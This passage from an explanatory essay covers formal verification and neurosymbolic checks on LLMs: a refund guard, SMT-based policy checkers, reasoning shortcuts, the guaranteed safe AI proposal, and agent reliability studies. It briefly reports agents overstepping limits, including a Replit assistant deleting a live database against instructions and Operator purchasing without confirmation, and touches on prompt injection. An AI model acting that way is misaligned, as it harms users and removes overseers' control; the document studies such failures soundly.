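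Marcus goes further and claims that nobody can really align an LLM, meaning make it dependably act on human values and intentions, because it has no explicit values or knowledge of the world to constrain it. The argument holds only if LLMs contain no such representations, which is still an open question, and if a system without explicit values can't dependably behave well, which is doubtful, since people follow many norms they couldn't state. The claim is more convincing if it is about proof. To prove that a system respects a value, someone has to write the value down and connect it to what the system does, and a network could behave well even if nobody could do that.

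Even then, the written value could be in a program outside the network that blocks certain actions. Claude Code already has many such programs, but Marcus writes that it makes plenty of mistakes and can't be trusted.

### A refund rule, from sentence to proof

Suppose a shop lets an AI assistant approve a refund only if the amount is at most 500 and the purchase is at most 30 days old. Let *a* be the amount and *d* the age of the purchase in days. As a logical formula, the rule is

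Approve → (a ≤ 500 ∧ d ≤ 30)

The arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and". The formula forbids some approvals but doesn't require any, so an assistant that refused every customer would satisfy it.

Ana wants 420 back for a coat she bought 12 days ago. The LLM reads her message, finds the order and proposes a refund. Before any money is paid, a small conventional program, the guard, checks the two conditions. The refund goes through because 420 is at most 500 and 12 is at most 30. Ben also wants 420 back, but he bought his coat 45 days ago. He writes a persuasive letter, and the LLM proposes a refund for him too. The guard blocks it because 45 is more than 30. The letter can't affect this check because the guard never receives it.

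So far these are only two calculations about two customers. A proof covers all of them. The guard consists of two lines:

`if a <= 500 and d <= 30: pay`
`otherwise: refuse`

The claim to prove is that, for all values of *a* and *d*, the guard pays only if *a* ≤ 500 and *d* ≤ 30. Only one line of the program makes a payment, and the program reaches it only when both conditions are true, so the claim holds.

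For longer programs, engineers use an SMT solver, software that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. They give it a description of the program together with the opposite of what they want to prove:

Pay ↔ (a ≤ 500 ∧ d ≤ 30)
Pay ∧ (a > 500 ∨ d > 30)

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when" and ∨ means "or". No values satisfy both lines, and once the solver has shown this, nobody needs to test individual refunds. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the guard, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a three-day-old purchase of 900.

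The proof shows that the guard never pays when the amount it receives is above 500 or the age it receives is above 30. For this to be true of actual refunds, those inputs must be correct, the assistant must have no other way to make a payment, and the shop must run the same code that the engineers verified. The LLM can't get the date wrong if the guard looks it up in the shop's own records. But if the LLM supplies the age and wrongly writes 20 days for Ben's coat, the guard will pay him and the theorem will still be true. The proof also doesn't show whether 30 days is a sensible limit or whether Ben deserves his money.

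### Screening an LLM's output against rules

The refund guard is a simple case of a common design, in which a rule checker screens what an LLM produces. The checker takes the LLM's proposed answer or action, along with the relevant facts, and tests it against the rules. This guarantees that nothing gets through that breaks the rules as written, given the facts as recorded. The main difficulty is that companies write their policies in ordinary prose, which someone has to translate into logic.

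*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses an LLM to translate an agent's instructions and tool descriptions into Cedar, a language for permission rules. A conventional program then checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, while another LLM judges whether the rules mean the same as the instructions. When both accept the result, a separate engine enforces the rules as the agent works. The engine applies the rules exactly, but only an LLM checks that they match the original instructions.

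Peer and Stabinger (2025), in *ATA*, translate an insurance policy's terms and conditions into formal rules once, so that experts can correct the rules before anyone uses them. An LLM then turns each customer's claim into a list of facts, and a theorem prover decides whether the policy covers it. With corrected rules, this system beat a larger reasoning model by more than ten percentage points. Peer and Stabinger also describe it as immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the AI in a document. The prover can't take instructions from a claim, but the LLM still reads the claim, so clever wording might lead it to record the wrong facts.

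The most thoroughly measured checker of this kind is Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which Amazon Web Services offers as a safeguard for chatbots. ARc is unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmarks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes it, and the results given here come from another version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

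ARc first has an LLM translate a company's policy into a set of logical rules, M, which experts can then correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs separately translate the exchange into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. If their translations agree, an SMT solver compares them with the policy. It returns "valid" only when the conclusion has to be true given the policy and the premises:

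M ∧ P ⊨ C

If the policy and premises rule out the conclusion, the solver returns "invalid". If they allow it to be either true or false, the solver gives an example of each.

In one of the paper's examples, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10% tax is added at the end, so the total is $35.75. A chatbot therefore told a senior with $35.40 that it wasn't enough, and two Claude models accepted the answer. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9. Using the credit cuts the senior discount to 25%, but brings the total to just under $35.34. The solver found this combination, so ARc didn't approve the chatbot's answer.

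The researchers tested ARc's accuracy on such judgements with 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents. They created many of the wrong answers by removing or reversing conditions in correct ones. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions in total, without anyone correcting the rules beforehand.

| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were right | Share of correct answers approved |
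|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges must agree, no solver | 366 | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% |

The paper's headline figure is a "soundness" of 99.4%, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (1 − 10/1,689). ARc refused most of the answers, and a refusal can't be a wrong approval, so a checker that refused everything would score 100%. The researchers chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. A customer who has received an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 10 times out of 179, or about one in eighteen.

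By that measure, ARc was only two percentage points better than three LLM judges with no solver, and the judges approved more than twice as many correct answers. Much of ARc's advantage in this test therefore came from approving fewer answers. The solver's deductions are exact, so most of the ten errors presumably arose in translation.

Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. The researchers spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy. The policy says early on that passengers who don't take a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The automatic translation had made the first statement an absolute rule, which conflicted with the rule for passengers denied boarding. Before the corrections, ARc wrongly approved two of the 62 test answers. Afterwards it wrongly approved none, and the share of correct answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%.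 The test was small, and the researchers had used some of the same examples while making the corrections.

Other systems combine exact checks with looser ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes one for reports on damaged medical devices. The system compares dates and serial numbers exactly with the source material and uses a similarity score for ordinary prose. It caught over 83% of the invented details that it checks exactly and 72% of those in prose. An exact comparison can still miss an invented date if the software doesn't pick out the date from the text.

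Some rule layers give no guarantee. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes "contracts" that set conditions on an LLM's inputs and outputs. If an output fails, the LLM gets an error message and tries again. If it keeps failing, the software can return the unchecked output. This keeps the service running, but a refund guard that worked this way would eventually let Ben's refund through.

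### Planning from what a network sees

A robot needs a different arrangement, because its facts come from cameras. In the planner design, a network turns images into statements such as "the red block is on the blue block". A symbolic planner uses these statements, the rules and a goal to search for a sequence of actions. It checks that the conditions for each action will hold when its turn comes and that the last action achieves the goal. Other networks or control programs then carry out the plan. The plan is guaranteed to reach the goal without breaking a rule, as long as the starting facts are right and every action has exactly the effects that its rule lists.

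*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) reports success rates of 94.5% to 99.5% for this approach in VirtualHome, a simulated household, and 90.3% to 97.8% in ALFWorld, a similar environment. The network only had to pick out a few relevant facts, and a small model with a planner was more reliable than a much larger model that did the whole task alone.

The Tower of Hanoi experiment that Marcus cites shows in more detail what the planner contributes. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot arm and numbered blocks instead of disks. Their hybrid learned its rules and movements from 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks, with some labels added by people, and never saw a complete game. They compared it with two versions of π0, an open robot model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, and trained both further on 300 recorded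 games. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", while an outside planner gave the other the correct next step at every stage. Training took 34 minutes for the hybrid and more than a day and a half for each version of π0.

| Task (50 attempts each) | Hybrid | π0 with one command | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks, seven moves | 95% | 34% | 0% |
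| Four blocks, fifteen moves | 78% | 0% | 0% |

The last column complicates Marcus's reading. The version of π0 that was given a correct plan never finished a game, which suggests that an inability to plan wasn't the only problem. Duggan and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor movement, such as repeatedly missing a grasp, and a rough calculation supports them. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, seven in a row succeed 0.87⁷ or about 38% of the time, close to the 34% they measured. For the hybrid, at 99% per move, the same calculation gives 93%, and they measured 95%. So the gap on three blocks could come almost entirely from more accurate movement.

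The four-block result is better evidence for Marcus. π0 with one command should have succeeded about 12% of the time by that calculation, but it never did. Both versions seemed to repeat the three-block solution, which starts by moving the top block to the right-hand platform. With four blocks, the top block has to go to the middle first. Even the version explicitly told to put it there kept heading right, and a block ended up in the middle only when the arm accidentally dropped it on the way past.

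The hybrid still failed 22% of the time with four blocks, even though its planner produces plans that obey the rules. The MOVE rule doesn't account for dropped blocks, so the robot can fail to carry out a correct plan.

Duggan and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 could do the planning. They gave it the rules and pictures of the start and the goal. Of its 50 plans, 84% were optimal and the rest were invalid. Newer models may well do better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. The invalid plans need not have been dangerous, because a short program that applied the MOVE rule to each step, given the correct starting position, would have rejected them before the arm moved.

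### Letting a network propose and a small program decide

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. The check works the same way whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or an unreliable LLM.

Mathematicians can use the same principle for proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic. For example, suppose a network has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to some whole number added to itself. Call the two numbers a + a and b + b. The network has to propose a number that gives their sum when added to itself. If it proposes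 a + b, the kernel can confirm that (a + b) + (a + b) equals the sum, but if it proposes a × b, the proof fails.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, works this way on much harder problems. A network proposes steps and intermediate results, and Lean checks them. As Chiatti and colleagues point out, Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct even though AlphaProof can't explain why it chose a particular step. If every step passes the check by Lean's kernel, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This guarantee depends on the kernel being correct and on people having written the statement they meant, but not on the network being honest or competent.

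This is the strongest guarantee of the three designs, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The refund guard has the same advantage, since it will block Ben's refund regardless of what the LLM computed when proposing it. Hybrids are therefore checkable where an explicit program makes the final decision, but this falls far short of making the whole system readable.

The same design can check programs. Livshits describes Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues for checking LLM-written code that sets up computers, for example by creating files or installing software. The user's request becomes a formal query in a language meant to be easy to read, and the user confirms that the query matches what they wanted. Astrogator then calculates what the code would do and compares this with the query. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs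 and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. This is useful but much less reliable than Lean, because any description of a real computer system leaves things out, while mathematical definitions are exact.

Livshits doubts that busy programmers will read the queries carefully, because many who code with LLMs accept every change by default. He would rather build hard limits into code generation, so that an LLM couldn't, for example, produce a program that reads a list without first checking its length. Chiatti and colleagues describe a general version of this idea, in which an extra layer assigns zero probability to any output that might break a constraint. The LLM then can't produce that output, but someone still has to decide what to forbid.

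### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Each of these systems leaves something out that a guarantee about a powerful AI would need. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed a general scheme with three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world outside it
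- a specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a certificate, open to audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

In the refund example, the specification is the formula and the solver is the verifier. The world model would have to describe the shop's records and payment system, for instance by stating that each approval moves money once. Such a model is easy to write, but one for an AI that ran a chemical plant would have to cover the chemistry, the equipment, how both can fail, and what the staff might do. Because the world can be uncertain, the certificate may have to limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

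The proposal is only loosely connected to the symbolic critique. It requires an explicit world model and specification, but the AI that acts can be an ordinary neural network, so someone who thinks Marcus is wrong about AGI could still support it. Better LLMs might make the proposal more practical, since they could help write the world models and search for proofs.

Governments have funded research in this direction. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation started a separate programme with the charitable funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures on the safety of autonomous systems that learn. Its researchers met others in the field in February 2025. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), lists some of the basic questions as unsolved,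 such as how to define safety in a way that fits the situation and that a computer can analyse. It adds that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. In August 2026, Chiatti and colleagues still described balancing strong assurances against the difficulty of scaling them up as a central open problem, especially in complex real-world settings.

As of 2026, the parts of the scheme work separately on narrow problems. ARc has a specification and a verifier, but it checks only whether an answer follows from a policy and doesn't model the consequences of acting on the answer. The Tufts planner has a world model, but it covers only blocks on a table and leaves out dropped blocks. Neither comes close to covering an agent that can run any program and contact anyone.

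The world model is probably the hardest part of a checkable system to extend. If the strong version of the symbolic critique is right, AGI needs such a model too, so a way for machines to build accurate, readable models from raw data would bring both AGI and checkable systems closer.

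## Where verification stops

A proof about a rule in a neurosymbolic system holds for every input, but it is only about the symbols in the rule. Whether it also holds for the customers, pedestrians or viruses they represent depends on parts of the system that the proof doesn't cover. Even so, supporters of these systems often treat "neurosymbolic" and "verifiable" as near synonyms.

### Symbols with the wrong meaning

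In many hybrids, a network has to learn what the symbols refer to. Labelling every object in every image is expensive, so engineers usually give the network only the inputs and the correct final answers, with fixed rules that derive the answers from the symbols. The network can then reach the right answers through the wrong symbols, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, studied a simple case. The system sees two images of handwritten digits between 0 and 4. A network reads each image as a number, and a fixed rule adds the two numbers. During training, the system learns only whether the sum is right, and it sees only four sums:

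0 + 0 = 0
0 + 1 = 1
2 + 3 = 5
2 + 4 = 6

Let r(2) be the number the network reads when it sees a handwritten 2, and so on for the other digits. The first sum requires r(0) + r(0) = 0, so r(0) must be 0. The second then requires r(1) to be 1. That leaves two equations for three unknowns:

r(2) + r(3) = 5
r(2) + r(4) = 6

Every reading has to be between 0 and 4. If r(2) were 0 or 1, r(4) would be 6 or 5, so r(2) can only be 2, 3 or 4. Each choice fixes the other two readings.

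| How the network reads 2, 3 and 4 | Its answer to 2 + 3 | Its answer to 2 + 4 | Its answer to 3 + 4, which it never saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

All three networks would get a perfect score in training, and we couldn't tell them apart by adding a million more images of the same four sums. The rule for addition is correct, and the system always applies it correctly. But each wrong reading gives the wrong sum for all eleven other pairs of these digits except 1 + 1.

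The experiment's results were much as this arithmetic predicts. The researchers trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on the four sums. All three got at least 90% of such sums right while reading only about 43% of the digits correctly. Their accuracy on the sums they hadn't seen was barely above zero.

The same thing can happen in a car. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) considers the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop at the right times. Even training images with every combination of pedestrians and lights wouldn't expose the mistake, because both symbols have the same effect. But if someone put the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency, it could drive at people in the road.

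The mistake also undermines proofs. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is true, and the proof would be correct even if the symbol stayed false in front of a real person. When Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues tested a system on real dashcam images, it scored 72% for choosing safe actions but only 34% for recognising the objects and conditions that justified them. (These are F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms.) Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, since some of the 21 things it had to recognise are probably rare.

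*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which allow some symbols to be swapped without changing the answers. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder kind, in which a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. For example, a car can satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" by never reporting a pedestrian.

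Systems with shortcuts can still be useful. Marconato and colleagues point out in the 2025 overview that shortcuts affect neither a system's accuracy on familiar cases nor its compliance with its rules. Someone who only wants correct answers to the four kinds of sum used in training has no reason to care how the network classifies a 3.

Some shortcuts are also easy to remove. In the digit task, adding examples of 2 + 2 = 4 would force r(2) to be 2, which would determine the other readings. Requiring a different reading for each digit would work too, because the second row of the table uses 3 twice and the third row reads both 1 and 3 as 1. That requirement wouldn't help the car, because a network could swap "pedestrian" and "red light" and still give each a different reading.

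Labelling the objects themselves is the most direct remedy, but it takes the most work. Another remedy is to tie each symbol to a few typical examples. According to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), earlier work showed that this avoids shortcuts as long as the examples for different symbols are distinct enough. The BEARS method is instead meant to reveal which symbols are doubtful. It trains several networks that all give the right answers but differ as much as possible in how they map images to symbols, and it lowers the system's confidence wherever they disagree. For one system in the digit task, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual digits from 69 to 37 percentage points.

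The 2025 overview still lists finding an effective remedy that takes few resources as an open problem. Until someone finds one, engineers who want to rely on a proof have to test the symbols separately from the answers. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes it a condition of any meaningful guarantee that the model uses symbols in a way compatible with what the people who wrote the specification meant by them.

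### Correct rules applied to wrong facts

A network that has learned the right meanings will still make mistakes. Suppose the shop with the 30-day refund rule also accepts returns of goods bought elsewhere, so it can't look up the purchase date in its records. An LLM reads the date from a photograph of the receipt and gets it wrong in 2% of requests. The theorem about the guard remains true, but in 10,000 requests the guard will apply its rule to about 200 wrong dates.

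Most of these errors may do no harm, because a coat bought 12 days ago still qualifies if the LLM reads 13. The shop pays wrongly only when an error moves a purchase across the 30-day limit. It can therefore claim that at most 2% of requests lead to a wrong payment because of a misread date.

An agent has more chances to misread something in a long task than in a short one. If it has to interpret 50 results and gets each one wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 50 right in only about 36% of tasks (0.98⁵⁰). Chiatti and colleagues warn that an early misreading can cascade into later steps. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) note in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that most tests of agents score only whether the task was completed, which hides the step that failed.

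The average error rate is also a poor guide when people have a reason to cause errors. If a smudge in the right place makes the LLM read 45 days as 15, then Ben, whose coat is 45 days old, can smudge his receipt on purpose and tell others how to do the same.

The obvious solution is to verify the network itself, but *Science of Safe AI* describes vision systems as difficult to verify. Much of the research on their robustness considers only small numerical changes to an image, while the problems in practice come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene. Monitoring the system while it runs is also limited, because the correct answer isn't available then to compare with its output.

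A defender can reply that a 2% limit is far better than none. An LLM that read the receipt and applied the policy would also make reasoning mistakes, and nobody could put a firm limit on those. The shop could also have two models read each receipt and send any disagreement to a person. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, of cases, although two models may well misread the same blurred receipt.

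The best remedy is to avoid perception, as the shop does when it takes the date from its own records, but a car can't do this. It is also hard to turn what a network perceives into explicit code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on extracting learned knowledge into verified programs, but says that a system limited to such programs would lose some of its abilities. It compares the problem to that of a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognise their own mother.

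### "Do no harm" and the missing model of the world

The refund rule needs only two numbers. Suppose the shop wants its assistant never to harm a customer. The formula is easy to start:

Act → ¬Harm

The symbol ¬ means "not", so the assistant may act only if the action does no harm. But somebody has to define Harm. It isn't obvious whether it includes refusing a refund one day past the limit to someone who needs the money for rent, or approving a purchase the customer will regret.

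*Science of Safe AI* finds no single concise definition of safety either. Its suggestions range from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit", which a computer can check, to "bad things do not happen", which a computer can't. The paper reports agreement that harm depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could be dangerous in the home of someone who needs help to get around.

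LLMs don't yet translate people's wishes into logic reliably enough to solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that LLM translations usually follow the formal language's grammar but often change the original meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation can give false assurance.

Even with a perfect definition of harm, we would need a model of the world to predict which actions cause it. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such models are far out of reach. He is responding to the guaranteed safe AI proposal and to a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who hoped for mathematical proofs that DNA synthesis machines and drones are safe.

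One of his examples is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. The proof didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If these figures are right, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

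Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless is harder still, because someone would have to predict what it does in a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate data about its starting point, and Google researchers' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the physical machine matches the design, so someone would have to keep inspecting it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes a similar view of the biology, and argues that verified software is welcome but no substitute for work on AI safety.

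A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a much harder problem than the one in the proposals. Nobody has to simulate a human body to prove that a machine can't synthesise certain known pathogens. For example, engineers could specify that it must never produce any 50-letter sequence on a given list. Checking this only involves comparing strings of letters, so they could verify the checking program in much the same way as the refund guard. The commenter's other examples from the proposals include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in a permitted location.

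The objection succeeds for these examples, but they are much narrower than a guarantee of safety. The list wouldn't include a pathogen that nobody had thought of, and a customer could order harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them. Engineers may be able to prove that a machine never produces a listed sequence, but they can't prove that it never contributes to an epidemic.

Defenders also expect AI to do much of the work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that few engineers have been able to use verification tools, and that verified software has taken enormous effort to produce. Coding agents could make verification easy enough to use widely. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he thinks writing the specification and building the model are harder. Experts have worked on these problems for decades, so he doubts that adding many human-level AIs would solve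 them quickly. If only AI far beyond human ability can solve them, the solutions will come too late to make the first such systems safe.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the danger a narrow specification can capture, and less about proofs. Defenders can point to specific catastrophes that begin with a specific machine, such as a DNA synthesiser, while Dickson's example is misinformation, where even a genuine photograph with a false caption may mislead people. An AI that persuades people to act for it is more like the misinformation case.

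The strong version of the symbolic critique suggests another approach, in which machines learn structured models of the world from data. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why this would help only up to a point. A model learned from observations can differ from reality, so people still have to test it against the world. This problem doesn't arise when a program checks a mathematical proof, because only the formal system matters there. People might find errors in a learned model sooner if its structure were readable. But a certificate that the probability of harm is at most one in a million relies on the same model, and the number will be wrong if the model leaves out something important.

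### Code too large to read, and readable systems that do less

Explicit code can be almost as hard to understand as a network. If Marcus is right to count Claude Code's harness as symbolic AI, then some symbolic AI is probably too complex for one person to understand fully. The file he singled out has 486 branch points, and 30 independent yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a billion combinations. Many of the file's branches depend on one another, which greatly reduces the number of possible paths, but there are still too many for anyone to check by reading. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 2,500 hours to read the harness's half a million lines. That is more than a year of full-time work, and the developers would have changed the code long before the reviewer finished.

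However, nobody needs to understand all of it if a small, separate program controls what the agent can access. Lean's kernel plays a similar role for mathematical proofs. *AI Security Priorities* calls for similar protection for agents, such as proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that a process can read and write only the files it is allowed to. If the software that enforces these limits is correct, no fault in the half a million lines around the model can let the agent exceed them. The Singapore report lists the more ambitious option of building whole systems from small verified components, starting with the hardware.

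The limits don't determine what the agent does inside them. An agent allowed to run Python programs in one folder can do anything there that Python can, including deleting a year's work.

A different approach is to make the whole system readable, as Case and Danger did with AlexNot, a program that solves puzzles without a neural network. It receives a few pairs of coloured grids for each puzzle and looks for a short program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger call this score comparable to those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest and put the cost at less than a five-thousandth of theirs. But the contest entries ran on private tasks, and AlexNot ran on public ones that anyone can study.

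A short program can fit all the examples in a puzzle and still express the wrong rule, just as a network can get all four sums right and misread the digits. AlexNot's advantage is that a person can read the program and may notice the mistake.

AlexNot's programs are readable, but it fails about 87% of the public tasks. Case and Danger got better results by combining it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. When the winning answer comes from NVARC, though, there is no short program to read. The largest neural models are now tested on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where the best score under the minimal harness was 81.2% in November 2026. Case and Danger have only sketched how AlexNot might play these games. The tests are different, so the scores don't measure the gap precisely, but a company that chose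 the readable kind of system in 2026 would give up a great deal of ability.

AlexNot is weak evidence about the long run, because two people built it as a minimal experiment and far more money has gone into neural networks. Case and Danger think neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone, and they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. But a person could read only part of such a hybrid.

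### Which guarantees survive

The most mature way to verify LLM agents is to check their actions while they work, as the refund guard does. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, it is the only method that companies have demonstrably put into production. Its guarantees cover only one or a few steps at a time, so a sequence of permitted steps can still do harm. If the limit is 500 per refund, an assistant could refund a 900 coat in two payments of 450. The shop can prevent this by limiting the total refund for each order, and engineers can prove that the new guard enforces that limit. But someone has to think of each harmful sequence beforehand.

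Blocking an action can also leave a task in a bad state. If the guard stops a refund after the assistant has cancelled the customer's replacement order, the customer has neither the coat nor the money. The review highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, where blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. This is one study, though two other benchmarks show a similar pattern.

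The table shows how quickly the guarantees weaken as the claims become broader.

| Claim | Can engineers prove it? | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This mathematical statement follows from the axioms | Yes | Whether it is the statement people meant |
| The guard never pays out more than 500 per order | Yes | Whether the amounts and order numbers it receives are correct |
| The agent can't read files outside one folder | Yes, if the software that enforces the limit is small enough to verify | What the agent does inside the folder, and whether the hardware works |
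| The car stops for every pedestrian | Only for whatever its "pedestrian" symbol detects | Whether the symbol is true whenever a person is there |
| An agent with email, money and the ability to run code does no harm | No | What counts as harm, and what its actions will lead to |

Engineers can more easily guarantee how an agent will behave if they remove some of its abilities. An agent without internet access can't email a stranger, and engineers may be able to prove that it has no access. But it also can't book a flight or answer a customer, which are the kinds of tasks people buy agents to do.

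## Harm from systems that are unreliable but widely used

Companies sell agents for those tasks even though nobody can prove that the agents will do no harm. Critics such as Marcus think this is the main danger of AI today. It doesn't depend on AGI, because a mediocre system can do a great deal of damage if enough people use it for important tasks.

### Four numbers to multiply

The argument is easiest to assess as a multiplication:

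expected harm = number of uses × error rate × share of errors nobody catches × average damage per uncaught error

Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Staff and customers catch nine errors in ten, and each of the others costs someone $50. A few years later the developers have cut the error rate to a tenth of what it was, and a hundred times as many people use the assistant. (All these numbers are invented.)

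| | At first | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million | 100 million |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share nobody catches | 10% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Average damage | $50 | $50 |
| Expected harm | $50,000 | $500,000 |

If an assistant becomes ten times more reliable but handles a hundred times as many requests, it does ten times as much harm in total. Someone can therefore agree that AI is improving quickly and still think it is becoming more dangerous. But the benefits grow too, and if the harm per request falls from, say, five cents to half a cent, a company could easily afford to compensate people for it. The critics' argument is stronger when the people harmed aren't the ones who benefit, or when no payment could make up for the damage.

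The last two numbers may also get worse as the error rate improves. People who almost never see a mistake tend to stop looking for one. If the share of errors nobody catches rose from 10% to 50%, the harm in the right-hand column would be $2.5 million. The average damage can hide a rare disaster. If 9,999 of the 10,000 uncaught errors cost $50 each and the last one costs $50 million, that single error accounts for 99% of the harm, and we would learn almost nothing about it by studying the other 9,999.

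An agent is more likely to fail at longer tasks. One that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). It would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right to complete 99% of such tasks. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and the agent never repairs them. If the agent with 99% accuracy noticed and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, it would complete about 90% of the tasks. A failed task isn't always harmful. A customer who asks for a flight and gets no ticket will usually notice, but one whose ticket is for the wrong day may not find out until they reach the airport.

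The symbolic critique is relevant here because of its prediction that neural networks will stay unreliable even as they grow more capable. The formula itself doesn't refer to symbols, and a program made entirely of explicit rules could do just as much harm if it contained a bug.

### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this prediction. It begins with three failures of products already in use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. Average test scores can hide such problems because they don't distinguish an agent that always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, which people can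 learn to avoid, from one that fails at any task one time in ten.

The researchers, all at Princeton University, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, where the agent handles airline customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. They left out 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed the format of the data, and asked the agents how confident they were.

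One of their measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because people know what to expect from it. One that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores only 0.04.

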